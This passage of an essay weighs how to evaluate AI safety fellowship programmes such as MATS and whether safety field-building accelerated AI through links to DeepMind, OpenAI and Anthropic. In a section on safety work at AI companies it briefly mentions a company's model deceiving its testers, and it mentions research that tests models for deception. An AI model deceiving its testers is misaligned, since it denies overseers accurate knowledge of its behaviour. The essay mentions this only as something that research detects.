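Most of the other inputs are rough guesses too. The Center says it made them quickly and then adjusted them to be consistent, and Atlas's organisers were too busy to check the ones about Atlas. One reader asked which numbers came from data and which from the Center's own views. Another checked how the published code represented the funded scientist's exceptional ability and found every ability setting equal to one.

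The model also gives no value to policy work. Its results are meant as a starting point for discussion, and they can help two funders who disagree about Atlas find out whether they disagree about the students, the research topics or how much is lost by waiting. A reader of the AI Safety Camp assessment converted Holton and Yagudin's result into the Center's unit and got about 75 research years per million dollars, or about half that if new researchers take three years to get started. That is lower than the student group's 140, but the difference means little when one input can change the answer a thousandfold.

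### What to decide before the first cohort

An organisation that waits until it has results can always find a flattering measure. It should publish a dated plan before it opens applications, and the plan should settle the following:

1. **The main outcome.** One good choice is paid, full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision. The plan should list which jobs count, and record jobs in capabilities work separately.
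2. **The time to a first job.** This shows whether the programme speeds people up, which a simple count of alumni hides.
3. **The comparison group.** Organisers should keep every applicant's score, decide how close to the cut-off a rejected applicant must be to count, and say whether they will hold a lottery.
4. **Permission.** A box on the application form can ask people to let the organisation follow their careers even if it rejects them. Past applicants gave their details only for selection, so using those needs fresh consent or another proper legal basis.
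5. **The scoring.** Two people should score some of the same applications independently. If their scores are far apart, they probably have different ideas of a good applicant, and the cut-off means little.
6. **The person who checks outcomes.** He or she should look up each applicant's current job without knowing who got in.
7. **The full cost.** This includes staff, housing and computing as well as stipends.
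8. **The result that would change the programme.** For example, the organisers might promise to redesign it if fellows do no better than near-misses after three cohorts.

Before making such a promise, they should work out how large a difference the study could detect. A programme with 15 fellows a year could have a worthwhile effect and still find no clear difference after three cohorts. If that happens, it should pool its data with other programmes before closing.

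## Whether field-building sped up AI

Field-building may have brought the danger closer, which would be worse than wasting donors' money. People who feared advanced AI spent years telling clever and wealthy listeners that it was possible and would matter more than almost anything else, and some of those listeners decided to build it. People who met through the field, or were persuaded by its arguments, founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the three companies then raced each other. *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, from Ben's Bites, reproduces a New York Times summary according to which those most afraid of AI decided that they "should be the ones to build it". If field-builders can take credit for a recruit's whole career under the multiplier argument, they also have to take some blame when the recruit starts an AI company.

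A participant or an organisation's own records confirm some of the links in this history. Others are only claims by someone who might know, or guesses based on the order of events.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He spoke at the Singularity Summit that year, a talk listed in *Demis Hassabis*, DeepMind's page for a podcast interview. Hassabis also sought out Peter Thiel, one of the Singularity Institute's best-known supporters. He told the New York Times that he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel at a party, where he got his attention by talking about chess. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider.

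Some sources claim that Yudkowsky had a part in this. *Book Review*, a summary of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says only that Yudkowsky "played a role".

Demis Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Peter Thiel, so he would probably have found another way to reach him. But few investors in 2010 wanted to fund advanced AI. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same history, says that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because the idea was unfashionable, and that by late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. If that is right, DeepMind might have found its first funding elsewhere within two or three years. This is a rough guess, because the company was still short enough of money in 2014 to sell itself to Google. Jaan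 Tallinn also invested, but by his own account only in later rounds, and he ended up with about 1% of the company.

### OpenAI

Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, made the boldest claim about its origins. In a February 2023 tweet, which Smoking Robot (2023) reprints, he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". As a co-founder, Altman should know what influenced that decision. But Yudkowsky had been publicly blaming people like Altman for humanity's likely extinction, so Altman also had a reason to embarrass him by crediting him with speeding up AGI.

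Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and FLI's Puerto Rico conference may also have contributed, but this is conjecture. Elon Musk, who had praised the book and paid for most of FLI's first grants, helped to found OpenAI later in 2015. One forum commenter concluded that OpenAI probably wouldn't exist without Bostrom, Russell and FLI, but that is a guess about what Musk would otherwise have done. Yudkowsky has complained that AI researchers were beginning to cooperate and that OpenAI's launch destroyed this. If he is right, the 2015 meetings were reducing competition until Musk, one of their main donors, helped to launch OpenAI.

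Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is documented, but it came in 2017, too late to explain the company's founding. A commenter on *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* thinks the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy ever made. The aim was to get a seat on OpenAI's board rather than give the company more money, and the commenter believes the seat led OpenAI to put more emphasis on alignment. It is hard to know how much a single director changed, and much of OpenAI's safety team later left anyway to start Anthropic.

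### Anthropic

Anthropic has the best-documented links to the field. Dario and Daniela Amodei have described how its small founding group left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. The group believed that to study the safety of the most capable models, they had to build models that were nearly as capable. Dario Amodei said at the time that Anthropic should not race ahead, build bigger models than its competitors or add to the hype. By early 2026 the company was competing for the lead, and investors valued it at $380 billion.

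Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX all invested in Anthropic, and field-building programmes helped supply its staff. Neel Nanda, for example, had been fairly sure he would go into finance. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he credits LessWrong, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships, including one at FHI, among other things, with changing his direction. He then joined Anthropic to study what happens inside AI models, and now does similar work at Google DeepMind.

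The claim that Anthropic would not exist without the field is still a conjecture. Its founders had experience at a leading AI company, and other investors might have backed them. But the founders would have had less reason to leave OpenAI if they had not been worried about safety, a concern the field had spent years spreading.

### The replies

Asya Bergal, who wrote the Coefficient essay in which Nanda appears, discussed the charge with readers in March 2026. One had written that field-building has "probably been strongly net negative to date" if the three companies count as its results.

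Oliver Habryka of Lightcone answered that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with everything else it produced. He said people who want to know what to do about AI can now turn to a community that has worried about it for a long time, in public and for altruistic reasons. He thought this benefit might outweigh the harm from the acceleration, though he also found it plausible that the reader was right. Bergal gave a similar answer, and thought the world would be worse off without the movement.

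This is a fair accounting, but it treats helping the companies and warning about AI as inseparable. Yudkowsky could have written his essays without introducing anyone to an investor, and Tallinn could have funded research without buying shares. Where the help to a company was avoidable, the movement's achievements don't excuse it. The benefits Habryka lists are also mostly a good reputation and ideas, which don't make anyone safer until a government or company uses them.

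Bergal also doubted that field-builders had brought AI forward by much. She argued that without them, the world would have gained little useful time and would be facing the same dangers with less understanding. She may be right, since AI has obvious commercial uses and large technology companies would have pursued it eventually. But nobody in the exchange estimated how many months or years AI would have been delayed. She also compares a world with both the movement and the companies to a world with neither. The critic can reasonably prefer a third, in which people gave the warnings and used the extra years to prepare. Bergal calls her overall view a personal best guess. She works on the team that funds these programmes, though she does count Sam Bankman-Fried's actions among the substantial harms.

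Other defenders care more about who leads the race. They say that without DeepMind and OpenAI, advanced AI might have come from a bank, or from a technology company whose leaders had never thought about extinction. Amodei's support for slowing down is some evidence for this, because a chief executive with no history in the field would probably have been less willing to support it. But a voluntary halt needs all the leading companies to agree, so each new one makes a halt harder to arrange. Anthropic also ended up in the race, despite its early intention not to race ahead.

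The field probably brought advanced AI somewhat closer, though no one knows by how much. It most plausibly did so by helping DeepMind when few others would.

### Where today's trainees go

Bergal is more convincing about the present. AI now attracts so much money and attention that another course or fellowship can hardly make it more fashionable. But a programme can still supply AI companies with staff for capabilities work.

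In the March exchange, someone from MATS said that its alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by eight to one. An older MATS survey found a higher ratio of 35 to one, with 49% of alumni working or interning on alignment and 1.4% on capabilities. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The newer figure comes from tracking careers over time, so it may include people who moved to capabilities after answering the survey and people who never answered one.

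Whether eight to one is good enough depends on how much good and harm the recruits do:

*Net effect = (extra safety workers × benefit of each) − (extra capabilities workers × harm of each)*

If a programme produces eight safety workers for every capabilities worker, it breaks even when each capabilities worker does eight times as much harm as a safety worker does good. MATS argued in 2023 that adding one typical safety researcher would offset adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did pointless things such as image generation, while safety still had more easy problems to solve. At five, the programme does forty times as much good as harm. The person from MATS now thinks that one safety researcher offsets about 100 capabilities researchers, which would make it 800 times.

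These numbers are guesses by people who run the programme, and they describe typical researchers, whereas the charge about DeepMind and Anthropic concerns exceptional ones. If one graduate in a thousand founds a company that intensifies the race, that person could outweigh the other 999 but would barely change the ratio of job titles.

The formula also counts only extra workers, meaning people who would not have done that kind of work otherwise. The eight-to-one figure counts everyone. Consider a hypothetical programme with 90 alumni:

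| Who counts | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alumni | 80 | 10 | 8:1 |
| Extra workers, if 60 of the safety workers would have done safety work anyway | 20 | 10 | 2:1 |
| Extra workers, if eight of the capabilities workers would also have done the same work anyway | 20 | 2 | 10:1 |

MATS believed in 2023 that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway. Only about a tenth were undergraduates, and the typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject. MATS also tried to deter people who just wanted a job in AI by paying much less than an industry internship, requiring some knowledge of AI safety and advertising mostly within the field. This makes the last row more plausible than the middle one, at least for those cohorts. MATS has since become far better known, and more of its applicants may mainly want a route to a well-paid job.

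### Why a better ratio can mislead

A reader who defended MATS in the exchange used invented numbers to show that even a much worse record might be acceptable. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If MATS sends 500 people into each group, there are 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio improves to 7 to 1 even though half the alumni went into capabilities.

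Whether this makes the world safer depends on what kind of work safety needs. Suppose advanced AI requires 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers, it arrives in ten years, by which time safety researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of safety work. With the new recruits, it arrives in about nine and a half years, but safety researchers have done about 14,300 researcher-years. If only the total amount of safety work matters, the programme has helped.

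But some safety work can't be done faster by adding people. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and an experiment may have to wait for the result of an earlier one. The programme has left almost six months less for this work.

Some terrible programmes would also improve the ratio. One that sent 500 people into safety and 4,000 into capabilities would improve it to 9.3 to 1, but on the same assumptions, advanced AI would arrive nearly three years sooner.

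### Safety work inside AI companies

MATS's ratio presumably includes jobs on AI companies' safety teams as safety work. Some critics would say that at least part of the work in such jobs helps the company.

One reader in the March exchange explained that methods for controlling today's models may not work on systems far more capable than people, but they let companies release today's models sooner. An AI that confidently says false things is hard to sell, for example, so research on honesty is valuable even to a company that isn't concerned about the risk of extinction. If companies always deploy systems slightly more powerful than the control methods can handle, better methods will mostly lead to more powerful systems. Research on how models work internally can also give other engineers ideas for improving them.

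Defenders of field-building reply that safety researchers are a small share of the people improving AI but a large share of those making it safe, so their effect on safety probably matters more than their effect on AI progress. They also doubt that research aimed at safety could raise profits faster than research aimed at profits.

That seems right for most projects, but less so for those the company would have paid for even without any fear of catastrophe. There, the recruit mostly does work the company would otherwise have hired someone else to do. Evidence that the company's newest model deceives its testers is different, because it might delay a release.

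How safety jobs at AI companies are classified can change the verdict on a programme. If half of the 80 safety workers in the hypothetical programme worked at AI companies, and all of their work counted as capabilities work, the programme would have 40 people in safety and 50 in capabilities. Counting all of it that way is too harsh, because much of the work would be useful. But a programme that reports a ratio should at least say how many of its safety workers work at AI companies.

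### Habryka's test

Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks that some field-building is predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad, so the average effect isn't very informative. When a reader asked how to tell them apart, he suggested looking at where a programme places people. In his view, harmful programmes mostly place people where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, while useful ones place them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on, and to be accurate about it. He called this his best short answer and expected exceptions among individual organisations. The test favours his own organisation, though it may still be correct.

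MATS has mixed results on this test. Marius Hobbhahn went on to found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Adam Kaufman joined Redwood Research, an independent nonprofit. Both pass. But other alumni work for companies that make money by selling more capable models, and even those on safety teams will usually do better if their employer does. A funder could apply the test to each MATS research stream by asking where its last twenty fellows work and what their employers reward.

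The Curve, a conference that Rachel Weinberg founded, does better. It brings together people who disagree about AI to hear each other's arguments, which is close to what Habryka wants. Most of them presumably go back to the jobs they already had.

But the Singularity Summit would have passed the test for the same reason, since it existed to help people think about advanced AI. Yet if Mallaby's account is right, it was where DeepMind's founders met the man who introduced them to their first investor. The test is based on an event's purpose and doesn't account for whom people meet there. The organiser of a conference like The Curve could ask guests a year later which jobs, investments and companies had come out of it.
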